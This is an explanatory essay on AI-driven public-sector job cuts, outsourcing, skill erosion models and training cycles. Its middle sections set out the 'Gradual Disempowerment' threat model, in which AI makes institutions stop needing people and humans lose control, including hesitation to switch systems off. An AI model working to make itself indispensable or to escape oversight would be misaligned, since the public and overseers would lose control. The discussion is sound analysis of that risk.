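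The government also planned a "sinking lid" on agencies' operating budgets over four years, according to RNZ's *Nearly 9000 public sector jobs to go, government agencies to merge* (2026). An agency whose budget shrinks every year has good reason to start by cutting spending that mainly benefits other agencies.

By mid-2026 the cuts had hardly begun. *Hot off the Press on the SIZE of the Public Service* (Poole, 2026) quotes official data showing 63,912 full-time posts in June, 2 per cent more than a year before. But in November the Public Service Commission proposed cutting the Government Digital Delivery Agency from 158 permanent roles to 113. According to *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (NEWS WIRE, 2026), which draws on a union statement, the government had created the agency only seven months earlier to lead the public sector's use of digital technology. New Zealand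 might therefore repeat the IRS's experience and lose the people it needs in order to automate.

In *PSA says Greens public service announcement necessary to start rebuild* (2026), the Public Service Association, a union, says that staff shortages closed the country's round-the-clock geohazard monitoring centre twice within a few days. It blames earlier funding cuts for the closures, a kind of failure that budgets do not account for. The union was campaigning against the government at the time, and it does not claim that AI had replaced the missing staff.

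The Dutch plan depends on AI more directly. In October 2026 the government said it would cut 25,000 civil service posts, about 15 per cent, to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Some ministries, inspectorates and other agencies could lose up to 60 per cent of their staff. Short terms of office do not explain this plan well, because the full saving is nine years away. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) quotes Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, who doubts that the government will meet its targets, because it hired more people after earlier cuts. AI can also give officials more work. Chris Schmitz and colleagues documented 84 cases in 11 countries of people using AI to send governments a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests.

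These governments have not yet shown that AI can do most of the work of the posts they have cut or plan to cut, and the New Zealand and Dutch figures are still targets.

### The earlier experience with outsourcing

Governments were losing skills to contractors long before AI posed the same risk. New Zealand capped public service jobs until a Labour government removed the cap in 2018. According to AP, Labour said agencies had spent much more on contractors and consultants instead of hiring staff. Poole reports that the public service spent NZ$655 million on consultants in 2025/26, 7.2 per cent more than the year before.

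Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) why a contractor may cut costs too far. No contract can specify everything that matters, so the contractor can profit by saving on whatever the contract leaves out, even if the public loses more than the contractor gains. A contract can easily leave out a government agency's ability to take the work back. Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that governments which rely on consultants stop learning how to do the work themselves.

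An agency that can no longer do the work itself also has little bargaining power. Suppose it can do a job for $10 million a year and a contractor offers to do it for $8 million. As long as the agency keeps its own team, the contractor cannot charge more than $10 million. If the team is gone and bringing the work back would cost $15 million a year, the contractor can raise its price to almost $15 million unless a rival offers less.

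Institutions need expertise even to buy AI systems well. About 80 per cent of the IRS's AI projects involved contractors, but its procurement office lost over 40 per cent of its staff between May and June 2025. Officials told GAO that they then struggled to answer questions about existing contracts because the people who knew the technical details had left.

An agency that outsources work could later hire the contractor's employees, who still practise the skill, whereas nobody may be practising it if AI does the work. An AI supplier might be easier to replace than a contractor, provided several suppliers offer good systems. European governments have less choice if they want to avoid American or Chinese products, since few of the most advanced models come from Europe.

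### What happens if automation works

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* about AI doing the work well enough that institutions stop needing people. This is the opposite of the danger discussed so far, that a government dismisses people it will need later.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions serve people as well as they do. People openly influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly without harming themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the open forms of influence, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

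#### Why a state needs its people

A state needs people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply its laws. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and officials can use their judgement when a rule would produce an absurd result. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers also gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

A numerical example illustrates the tax argument. Suppose a government raises 80 of its 100 units of revenue by taxing people's work. Its leaders are considering a policy that is worth 5 units to them but would reduce everyone's earnings by a tenth. The policy would cost the government 8 units of revenue, so they drop it. If AI companies later provide 80 units and workers only 20, the same policy costs 2 units, and the leaders gain by adopting it.

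Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as an example, because their governments can act more independently of their citizens. But Norway became a major oil exporter and stayed a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions and kept taxing its people heavily, so it may show only that a country with both can cope with new wealth. Retired people are harder to reconcile with the theory. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote.

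Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue but expect them to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters might find the results too complex to judge. A government that could put down any protest with automated police would also risk less by restricting the vote.

#### Why states would let this happen

Governments and other institutions could stop depending on people even if no one wants that to happen. A state that relies on slower human officials and soldiers may fall behind rivals that use AI, much as a firm may lose sales to competitors that automate. Rulers who have no rivals abroad also have a reason to use AI, because a system under their control would not take bribes, build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

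The argument assumes that states that replace people perform better. States that neglected their human officials too soon could instead face suspended projects and unanswered letters. Competition would then favour the more cautious states until AI improved.

#### How one loss leads to another

The economy depends on people in a similar way. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers. If AI took over most work, people would earn a smaller share of income and so have less influence over what companies produce. Culture depends on people too. Beliefs that ruined their followers used to die out when those followers' communities failed, but AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs without human followers.

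Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why using one of these systems to repair another, for example by having the state regulate companies, may fail. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A successful repair can also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could go on buying what they need, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour such a payment when full automation is best for firms, but their model does not include this political dependence.

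In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the worst one, people cannot afford to live because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. The paper calls the risk substantial but does not model how much influence people would lose at each step.

Someone would presumably own the AI, and a state that depended on AI profits would need to keep those owners happy. Power might therefore pass to a small group of people rather than to machines. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control too, because AI would make decisions too fast and on too large a scale for them to follow. Even if the owners kept control, most people would still have lost influence.

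### Losing leverage and losing competence

People have leverage over an institution when it needs something they can withhold. This is different from being able to do the work. A tax office could preserve the country's ability to collect taxes without AI by keeping a fully trained manual team on standby, and still ignore a strike by that team as long as its AI kept running.

An institution can also become more dependent on people as it loses competence. When the IRS cut its staff, it lost competence but relied more on the specialists who remained, and it had to take some people back. Such reversals are evidence that the institution still needs people, because a state that had stopped depending on its staff could have dismissed them without harm.

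A loss of competence can reduce people's control over an AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right to switch a system off but hesitate to do so because it has no other way to get the work done. In the other direction, Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which would reduce competence before AI could do the work.

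*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) links the two losses in a chain that starts with short-sighted government. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People lose practice in making those decisions and eventually cannot challenge them. The paper calls this outcome irreversible, but managers at the IRS and the Education Department reversed some of their cuts within months or a few years, while the people they had dismissed were still available.

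Keeping officials in their posts would not by itself preserve people's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers human-AI teams that outperform people working alone but produce results that reflect human values less well. An official who approved whatever the AI recommended would still be counted as staff, but the public would have no more control over the decision than if the post were empty.

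Because of this difference, paying agencies to keep manual teams would help in an emergency but would not make the state depend on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues and strengthening democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because people gain more from evading the limits as AI becomes more valuable. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

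### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that people in this account are far too passive. He argues that the scenario, in which each loss of influence leads to the next, leaves out the reactions that could slow or reverse the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier groups.

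Public resistance to replacing officials with AI has already begun. The French government has given its public sector workers an AI assistant but says it will not accept AI that replaces them. In New Zealand, 53 per cent of people rejected the plan to have AI do the work of some dismissed public servants, according to *Poll* (2026), which the Public Service Association, a union, commissioned. The Green Party promised to reverse the job cuts.

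Jedlička is right that the scenario gives little space to organised opposition, but he goes too far in saying that it contains only feedback that makes things worse. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, and explain why each might fail. His historical examples also partly support their case, because the machine-breakers, as he accepts, had little lasting effect, and the screenwriters' strike put pressure on the studios only because the studios still needed writers.

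Much therefore depends on whether people resist while institutions still need them. Jedlička's most useful point is that people may react to what they expect AI to do long before it can do it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which these reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development. A widely believed warning could then prevent the outcome it predicts. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably welcome that, since they say it is still possible to intervene. Jedlička does not estimate how likely such a reaction is, and he allows that events could follow their scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

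He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already considered countries that limit AI, which they fear would become poorer and weaker than countries that did not. Who is right depends on how large an advantage a state gains by replacing its people, and there is not yet evidence of an advantage from the staff cuts of 2025 and 2026.

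## The view that the fault lies inside each organisation

An organisation can let its own competence decline even if it has no rivals and nobody else relies on its staff. Its managers may expect to leave before the loss becomes apparent, like the manager in the earlier example who closed his agency's team. They may also not notice the loss, because they measure what staff produce and not what they could do without automation. Taxes can also make a machine look cheaper than it is. If these are the main causes, an agreement between organisations would achieve little.

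*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models the first of these causes. One decision-maker chooses how much of one worker's job to hand to AI. The model contains no other firms, and the AI never fails.

### One worker and one tool

Let u be the share of her work that the worker delegates to AI, and S her current skill. Her output is

output = (1 − u) × S + u × (α + β × S − γ × u)

The first part is the work she does herself, and the second is the work she does with AI. The number α is the benefit of AI that does not depend on her skill, β measures how much her skill adds to the work she does with AI, and γ measures the diminishing returns that arise because she delegates the most suitable work first.

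Delegating also changes her skill:

yearly change in skill = κ × ((1 − u) × full skill − S)

κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. If she always delegates a quarter of her work, her skill gradually approaches three quarters of its full level.

The simplest case is β = 1, in which AI adds the same amount to everyone's output, regardless of skill. Output is then S + α × u − γ × u². For illustration, suppose α, γ and full skill are all 1 and κ is 0.3, so she produces 1 a year without AI.

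The decision-maker has to weigh AI's immediate benefit against the later cost of lost skill. If he discounts the future at a rate δ of 0.1 a year, a unit of skill lost today costs him 2.5 in total. It lowers output by 1 a year at first, but that loss shrinks by 0.3 a year as she relearns and counts for 0.1 a year less because it lies in the future, and 1/(0.3 + 0.1) is 2.5. Delegation destroys skill at the rate of 0.3 a year, so it costs 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75, for each unit of work delegated. AI is worth adopting only if its benefit is larger than that:

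α > κ × full skill / (δ + κ)

Above this threshold, the best share to delegate is

u = (α − κ × full skill / (δ + κ)) / (2γ)

The table compares this decision-maker with a more impatient one. A discount rate of 0.1 corresponds roughly to a ten-year horizon, and 0.5 to a two-year horizon.

| Discount rate | Work delegated | Output at first, compared with no AI | Output in the long run | Years before output falls below the no-AI level |
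|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% | +11% | −1.6% | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 31% | +21% | −10% | 3.9 |

### Why someone would accept a lasting loss

The patient decision-maker delegates even though he knows that output will end up 1.6 per cent lower. He gets almost seven years of higher output first, and at his discount rate the whole path is worth 1.6 per cent more than never using AI. Caosun and Aral therefore doubt that warnings about skill loss will prevent it, since their decision-maker already foresees the loss perfectly.

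With a discount rate of 0.1, this happens whenever α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range AI is not worth using, and above it output ends up higher than it would have been without AI. At a discount rate of 0.5 the range is wider, from about 0.38 to 1.63. Faster learning narrows the range, because lost practice then does more harm within the decision-maker's horizon.

Better AI can remove the loss of output while making the loss of skill worse. If α rises from 1 to 1.3, the patient decision-maker delegates 27.5 per cent of the work, and long-run output is 0.7 per cent above the no-AI level. But the worker loses 27.5 per cent of her skill, up from 12.5 per cent. This does no harm in a model where AI always works, but an organisation that needs workers who can take over when AI fails might prefer the weaker tool.

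### When the choice becomes a trap

Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where AI leaves a worker worse off over her lifetime, by her own judgment, than she would have been without it. A worker who decides for herself whether to use AI never falls into this trap, because she could have chosen not to use it.

A worker falls into the trap only when someone else decides how much of her work to delegate to AI. Suppose she discounts the future at 0.1 and her manager at 0.5. He delegates 31 per cent of her work and values the result almost 10 per cent more than having no AI, while she values it 2 per cent less. With these numbers, she loses whenever he delegates more than 25 per cent, which he does if his discount rate is above 0.3. Caosun and Aral use 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay three years. Such a manager would delegate 26 per cent, just enough to put her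 in the trap.

These calculations treat the worker's output as her reward. A salaried worker might receive little of the early gain and still take weaker skills to her next job, which would make the trap more likely. If her pay and prospects were secure, the later loss would fall mostly on the firm's owners. Caosun and Aral note that managers' interests can differ from those of long-term shareholders in the same way.

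In the model, a worker can escape the trap by giving up AI, and she then recovers half of her lost skill in about 2.3 years. The danger is greater when β is below 1, because then the least skilled workers gain most from AI, delegate most and lose skill fastest. In one of the paper's examples, workers who start with a skill level below about 1.67 end up with none, while those who start above it reach the full level of 5. A more impatient manager raises this threshold, so a beginner who would have become an expert under her own choices may lose all her skill under the manager's.

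All of this assumes that using AI always reduces skill on balance. Caosun and Aral accept that some tools teach their users. Their model, like Meng's, includes only one kind of skill, so it leaves out new skills that a worker gains by using AI.

### When managers cannot see the loss

A patient manager who measures badly can do more damage than an impatient one who measures well. Suppose he plans ten years ahead but assumes that the worker's skill will stay the same. In the example, he delegates half of her work, and output starts 25 per cent above the no-AI level but settles 25 per cent below it.

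Even then, AI would look useful in a simple test. The worker would produce 0.75 a year with AI and 0.5 if she stopped using it, so the manager would conclude that AI had raised her output by half. To measure AI's full effect, he would need to compare her with someone who had never delegated the work. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a study by Bondi and Johnson that similarly concludes that standard productivity measures may overstate AI's long-term benefits because they don't fully account for changes in skill. In *Borrowed expertise*, Brookings adds that today's experts benefit so much from AI partly because they built their judgement before they had access to it. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what people trained with AI will achieve.

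One accounting firm discovered only after removing its automated system that its employees could no longer do core accounting tasks, according to a 2023 case study described in TechRadar's *Researchers warn AI is eroding human skills*. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, said they learned of the problem from an accountant's passing remark, and that organisations rarely let outsiders study such failures. A single case does not establish how common they are.

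Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In her baseline projection, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5 per cent by 2035. Its capacity for work that AI does not cover falls by 41 per cent by 2035 and 79 per cent by 2050, but measures of output do not capture this larger loss. The dates depend on assumed rates of AI adoption and progress, and Catrinescu says she has no measurement of how quickly AI absorbs experts' knowledge.

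Caosun and Aral recommend testing people regularly without AI. In the example, a manager who learned how much harm lost skill does would cut delegation from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent. He would stop there because he is willing to accept the remaining loss.

Measuring the loss of skill would do less to influence a manager who already knows about it but expects to leave before its effects are felt. There is older evidence of this kind of short-termism. Repenning and Henderson, in *Making the Numbers*, cite accounting research which found that firms routinely give up long-term investment to improve current earnings, and are rewarded for it. They ask why this so rarely ends in disaster. One answer, from Rahmandad and colleagues (2016), in *Making the Numbers?*, is that a firm's capabilities have a tipping point, below which managing earnings can set off an accelerating decline. Neither paper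 measures how AI affects skill. Caosun and Aral propose an experiment to do so. Firms would randomly give some managers short-term bonuses and others bonuses tied to several years' results. Caosun and Aral expect managers with short-term bonuses to use more AI and their staff to lose more skill, but only where AI brings modest gains.

### Taxes that favour machines

A patient manager with perfect information can still automate too much if the prices he faces are wrong. Suppose a worker would do a task for $90 after tax, and an untaxed machine would do it for $110. If tax takes 25.5 per cent of what the employer pays for labour, hiring her costs about $121. The employer saves $11 by buying the machine, but the government loses $31 in tax. Overall, the change wastes $20.

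In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that the effective US tax on labour is 25.5 per cent, or 33.5 per cent including the benefits people lose when they work. The effective tax on the return from equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the tax reform of 2017. More generous write-offs, which let a business deduct the cost of equipment sooner, explain about half of the decline up to the 2010s.

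The 2017 reform temporarily let businesses deduct the whole cost in the first year. By mid-2025 the first-year deduction had fallen to 40 per cent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *OBBB Restores 100% First-Year Bonus Depreciation* (2025). A law passed that July restored the full deduction, and IRS guidance (2026) describes it as permanent for eligible property acquired after 19 January 2025. The conditions behind the 5 per cent estimate have therefore largely returned, although that estimate was not made for 2026.

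The tax bias towards equipment arises because wages are subject to payroll and income taxes. The write-off alone doesn't create it, since businesses already deduct wages in the year they pay them. Borrowing can increase the bias, because a business that deducts both the full cost of a machine and the interest on the loan may face a negative effective tax. A firm that rents AI by subscription benefits only if its supplier passes on the tax savings from the supplier's own equipment.

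Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that the best tax rates for raising the same revenue as the tax system of the 2010s would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. Compared with those rates, the 2010s system led firms to automate too much. Switching to them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4 per cent, but welfare would rise by the equivalent of only a 0.38 per cent increase in consumption.

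Zwick (2020), in *Discussion of “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, questions several of Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's assumptions, including the 10 per cent tax rate on capital and how strongly the supply of capital responds to its after-tax return. They assume that a 1 per cent rise in this return increases the supply by about 0.65 per cent, while Zwick points to an earlier estimate of 6 to 14 per cent. If he is right, taxing capital more heavily would discourage far more investment than they assume. They reply in effect that the earlier study measured how firms responded to a temporary tax break, which is different from the long-run supply of capital. They still find a bias towards automation when they assume a response of 1 per cent, but that is well below Zwick's range.

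The three economists also consider the case where people can choose how much to learn. Taxes on labour reduce the return on learning, which makes the bias more harmful and increases excess automation. The same taxes make a manual team on standby expensive compared with a second machine, because almost all of the team's cost is labour.

### Automation that saves very little

Some automation displaces workers without making production much cheaper. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Suppose a machine does a $50,000-a-year job for $49,000. The firm gains $1,000 a year, but if the displaced worker's next job pays 15 per cent less, she loses $7,500. A machine that did the job for $30,000 would save the firm $20,000, enough to compensate her and leave $12,500.

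By the time a firm automates its last tasks, it is usually almost indifferent between the machine and the worker. Automating these tasks does no harm if taxes are right and the worker can easily find an equally good job. But if taxes or problems in the labour market already hold employment too low, society loses little by preventing the least useful automation, and doing so keeps people in work.

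Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that the best automation tax is about 10 per cent if other taxes stay unchanged. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10 per cent, which rules out the $49,000 machine but not the $30,000 one. The three economists would rather fix the existing taxes where possible. In an interview for Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), Acemoglu said that this would leave automation decisions to businesses while removing "artificial incentives".

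Lost skill gives a firm another reason to avoid such automation. If automation saves 2 per cent but leaves a manual team out of practice, even a small chance of needing the team again could outweigh the saving. A patient firm would consider this risk to the extent that it expected to need the team itself.

### Where the two diagnoses meet

A worker's skill may be worth something outside her job. Caosun and Aral give the example of a software engineer in a city with many employers, who can leave because she codes well. They add this outside value to her payoff but not to the firm's. In the example with a discount rate of 0.1, if her skill is worth more than a sixth as much to her outside the job as in it, the firm puts her in the trap even when it is as patient as she is.

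An engineer who can easily change jobs can make her firm pay her more or let her keep practising, so the firm bears some of the cost of her lost skill. An engineer in a town with one employer has less power to insist. In either case, neither the engineer nor her employer has much reason to consider what her skill is worth to others, such as a hospital that might one day need to borrow her.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, study what happens when workers can change employers. In their model, AI does the task better than the worker but sometimes fails. Keeping the worker involved lowers output now but maintains the skill the firm will need when AI fails. A firm whose workers cannot leave keeps the least skilled most involved, because they have the most to learn. If workers can leave and firms offer similar pay, a firm can also attract people by offering jobs that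 build skill. Such jobs appeal most to the better workers, so the firm may keep them most involved instead.

Worker mobility lowers investment in skill when workers care little about what a job will teach them, but it may not when they care a great deal. Of two identical firms, one can end up building skill while the other hires from the shared pool of workers. One firm's decision to guard against AI failure then becomes a general training problem.

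In the earlier example from Caosun and Aral's model, suppose that each unit of the worker's skill is also worth 0.2 a year to outsiders. The table shows how much work a manager delegates, depending on his horizon and whether someone pays the firm for this outside benefit.

| | Firm receives nothing for the outside benefit | Firm receives 0.2 a year per unit of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 0.5 | 31% | 27.5% |
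| Discount rate 0.1 | 12.5% | 5% |

If 0.1 is the right discount rate, the best share to delegate is 5 per cent. Longer horizons alone would reduce the share actually delegated only to 12.5 per cent, because even a patient firm ignores benefits it does not receive. Paying for the outside benefit alone would hardly change the share, because the impatient manager gives little weight to payments that depend on skill years from now. Offsetting his impatience would take a payment of 1.4 a year per unit of skill, seven times what the skill is worth to outsiders.

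## The view that markets will replace the lost expertise

Paying firms for the value their workers' skills have to others may be unnecessary if markets replace lost expertise on their own. If automation leaves a profession with too few experienced people, employers will bid up their pay, more people will want to learn the work, and firms will have a reason to hire beginners again. On this view, the loss of expertise is temporary. Sceptics of such payments also argue that large employers already have good reason to train their own staff, that AI can both replace people and teach them, and that some skills are not worth keeping.

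### What happened to engineers

Economists have tested the argument about pay by studying engineers. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, explained why the number of engineers tends to swing between shortage and glut. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates his model with the founding of NASA in 1958. Employers suddenly wanted more engineers, but a degree took about four years. At first they could only compete for existing engineers, so pay jumped. The high pay attracted more students than employers could hire at that pay. When those students graduated, pay fell, fewer people enrolled, and another shortage followed.

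Suppose a profession has 100,000 members who earn $100,000 each, and cuts in entry-level jobs reduce it to 84,000. Suppose also that every 1,000 members lost raises pay by $1,000, and every extra $1,000 in pay attracts 500 more members, who arrive four years later.

| Years after the shortage appears | Members | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84,000 | $116,000 |
| 4 | 108,000 | $92,000 |
| 8 | 96,000 | $104,000 |
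| 12 | 102,000 | $98,000 |
| 16 | 99,000 | $101,000 |

Students choose the profession as if pay of $116,000 would last, so its numbers overshoot by 8,000. Each later error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction:

next error = −(response of supply to pay / response of demand to pay) × current error

In the example, a $1,000 change in pay changes supply by 500 people and demand by 1,000. The market settles whenever supply responds less to pay than demand does. If $1,000 attracted 1,250 people instead of 500, the shortage of 16,000 would turn into a glut of 20,000, then a shortage of 25,000, and the swings would keep growing.

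Students who look ahead can prevent much of this. If they all foresaw that pay would return to $100,000, they would enter in the right numbers and the shortage would end after four years. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model with partly forward-looking students fits the US data reasonably well, and that enrolment is highly sensitive to career prospects. They conclude that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future than students and employers do. This is a serious objection to paying for skills on the basis of a forecast about AI.

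Engineers mostly learn the basics at university, so a student who sees high pay can enrol without first finding an employer. A law graduate who needs a junior post to learn the work has no such option if those posts no longer exist. Ide observes that automation makes expertise more valuable while removing places to learn it. Beginners would then gain even more from working with a top expert, but they still could not borrow to pay for it.

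A long delay also makes the recovery less useful. If members needed ten years to become competent instead of four, the cycle in the table would take 40 years. Employers can sometimes shorten the wait by recruiting abroad, as American firms have done with engineers since the United States expanded temporary visas in 1990. Recruiting abroad would not help if other countries had cut their training too.

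### Hiring freezes that end by themselves

Firms might also resume training without any rise in experts' pay. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that have a fixed number of tasks and divide them between seniors and juniors. Juniors learn by working, and some become seniors in the next period:

seniors_next = (1 − senior exit rate) × seniors + q × (1 − junior exit rate) × juniors

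juniors = (tasks − output per senior × seniors) / output per junior

Here, q is the probability that a junior learns enough to become a senior. In the long run, firms need just enough juniors to replace the seniors who leave, so

juniors / seniors = senior exit rate / (q × (1 − junior exit rate))

This ratio does not include output, so AI that makes people more productive leaves firms with fewer workers but, eventually, the same proportion of juniors. The table follows one of the paper's simulations, in which AI raises a senior's output by 73 per cent and a junior's by 2 per cent.

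| | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| Period 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Period 2 | 24 | 40 |
| Period 3 | 30 | 26 |
| Period 4 | 28 | 31 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

In period 1, the existing seniors can do almost all the work, so firms nearly stop hiring juniors. By period 2, many seniors have left and hardly anyone has replaced them, so firms hire juniors again. With these rates of learning and leaving, the numbers of juniors and seniors swing whenever a senior does more than about 1.5 times as much work as a junior. The swings eventually die out if the ratio is below about four. Above that ratio, firms alternate permanently between hiring no juniors and being short of seniors.

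Some professions might avoid the initial freeze. If AI makes a service cheaper and customers buy much more of it, new firms open. They cannot all find experienced staff, so they hire juniors. The cycle then starts with a hiring boom, and the freeze comes once those juniors have become seniors.

The recovery depends on the model's assumption that AI helps people work faster but never does a task by itself, so a firm that runs short of seniors has to hire juniors. Entry-level automation may break that assumption. If AI could do the juniors' tasks for less than their wage, the firm could buy more AI instead, and training might not resume. The law firm in Garicano's example is in this position once AI reviews its contracts.

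Even a temporary freeze could last a long time. In the simulation, 41 per cent of seniors leave each period. If about 5 per cent leave each year, one period lasts about ten years, longer than most managers plan ahead. Friebel and colleagues call the juniors who start their careers in such a period a "lost cohort". The next cohort gains from the resulting shortage, but this doesn't compensate the lost one.

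US job advertisements show something like the first stage. Friebel and colleagues examined about 1.8 million postings by technology and finance firms from 2018 to 2025. After 2022, more firms advertised no junior posts, and the ratio of junior to senior postings fell. The researchers do not claim that AI caused this. They report no later surge in junior hiring, but if a period lasts ten years, the data end far too early to show one.

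### Employers that are hiring more beginners

Some large employers say they don't want to wait for a shortage. IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that a company without its own juniors may have to poach mid-level staff from competitors for 30 per cent more pay (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). These recruits also take time to learn how the company works. LaMoreaux expects companies that cut junior jobs to run short of mid-level managers (Fortune, 2026).

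Entry-level developers at IBM used to spend 34 hours a week writing code and now spend more time with clients or building new products. This change partly answers Garicano's objection, because juniors can still do useful work in return for training if their employer finds work that AI does badly. IBM also counts career changers and people returning to work as entry-level staff, so its plan is not limited to new graduates.

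Other employers have announced similar plans. Dropbox intends to enlarge its internship and graduate programmes by 25 per cent because younger workers are good at using AI, according to TechRadar's *IBM will actually start hiring entry-level human workers, rather than AI*. *Cognizant AI research puts $4.5tn on US job exposure* (Stan, 2026) reports that the IT services company Cognizant announced 1,500 graduate hires in September 2026. *After Workforce Cuts, Trump Administration Launches New Push To Recruit Tech, Early-Career* (Michelle, 2026) reports that the US government told agencies to recruit more early-career staff after cutting its workforce.

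These announcements show that some employers recognise the problem, but not how many people they will hire. In India's IT industry, where actual intake figures are available, graduate hiring has fallen. Tata Consultancy Services hired more than 110,000 engineering graduates four years ago but fewer than half as many in its 2026 financial year, according to CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples with developing future*. Infosys recruited about 80 per cent fewer graduates in its 2025 financial year than three years earlier. AI may not explain all of the decline, since many technology companies hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic.

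India's technology sector added about 135,000 people in its 2026 financial year, slightly more than the year before, even though campus recruitment fell. Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* attributes many of the new jobs to centres that multinational companies run in India. Growth in total employment can therefore hide a decline in training.

Firms in the same industry have also reached different conclusions. Mint's *How AI is reshaping IT employee pyramid in India* reports that Cognizant, Tech Mahindra and Sonata Software plan to hire more juniors, while Wipro, LTM and Coforge are adding middle managers. If the second group fills those posts with people the first group trained, it will be doing what Lovett fears.

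Large employers should gain the most from training their own senior staff, because they have more senior posts to fill. Yet *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a survey of managers, found that 43 per cent of large firms in the information economy expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years. This figure counts firms, not jobs, so large hiring increases at a few other firms could offset the reductions.

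Friebel and colleagues suggest a reason why firms' current hiring doesn't match their later needs. In one version of their model, people promoted from within are more productive than outsiders, as LaMoreaux believes. Firms then fill every senior post from within, but they still hire only as many juniors as the current work requires, because the chance that an extra junior will become a valuable senior is worth less to the firm than her wage.

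Hiring may also resume without restoring what juniors used to learn. In Catrinescu's baseline projection, junior employment stops falling in 2027, but the firm runs short of seniors from 2032. The average skill of its juniors continues to decline, from 0.73 at the start to 0.35 in 2050; a senior post requires at least 0.9. Like her other projections, these figures depend on assumed rates of AI progress.

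### AI as a teacher

A shortage of good mentors would matter less if AI could train people. In a 2025 trial at Harvard University, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to guide students through a problem one step at a time.

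Skills people learn with AI can last after they stop using it. In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues asked people to write cover letters without AI a day after practising. Those who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar effect among a company's customer support staff. When the AI assistant broke down, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they got it.

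However, the result depends on what the AI does for its user. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey one of two AI tools, or none, for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but scored 17 per cent lower than the others in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm but did not improve exam results. Lovett also cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which people who did better with AI did not keep that advantage without it.

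All these tests cover skills that people can practise in hours or weeks, so they don't show that AI can pass on the judgement a lawyer or an engineer acquires over ten years. Employers also may not choose the tools that teach best. A tool that makes a junior work through a problem saves less time than one that gives her the answer, and she can take what she learns to another firm.

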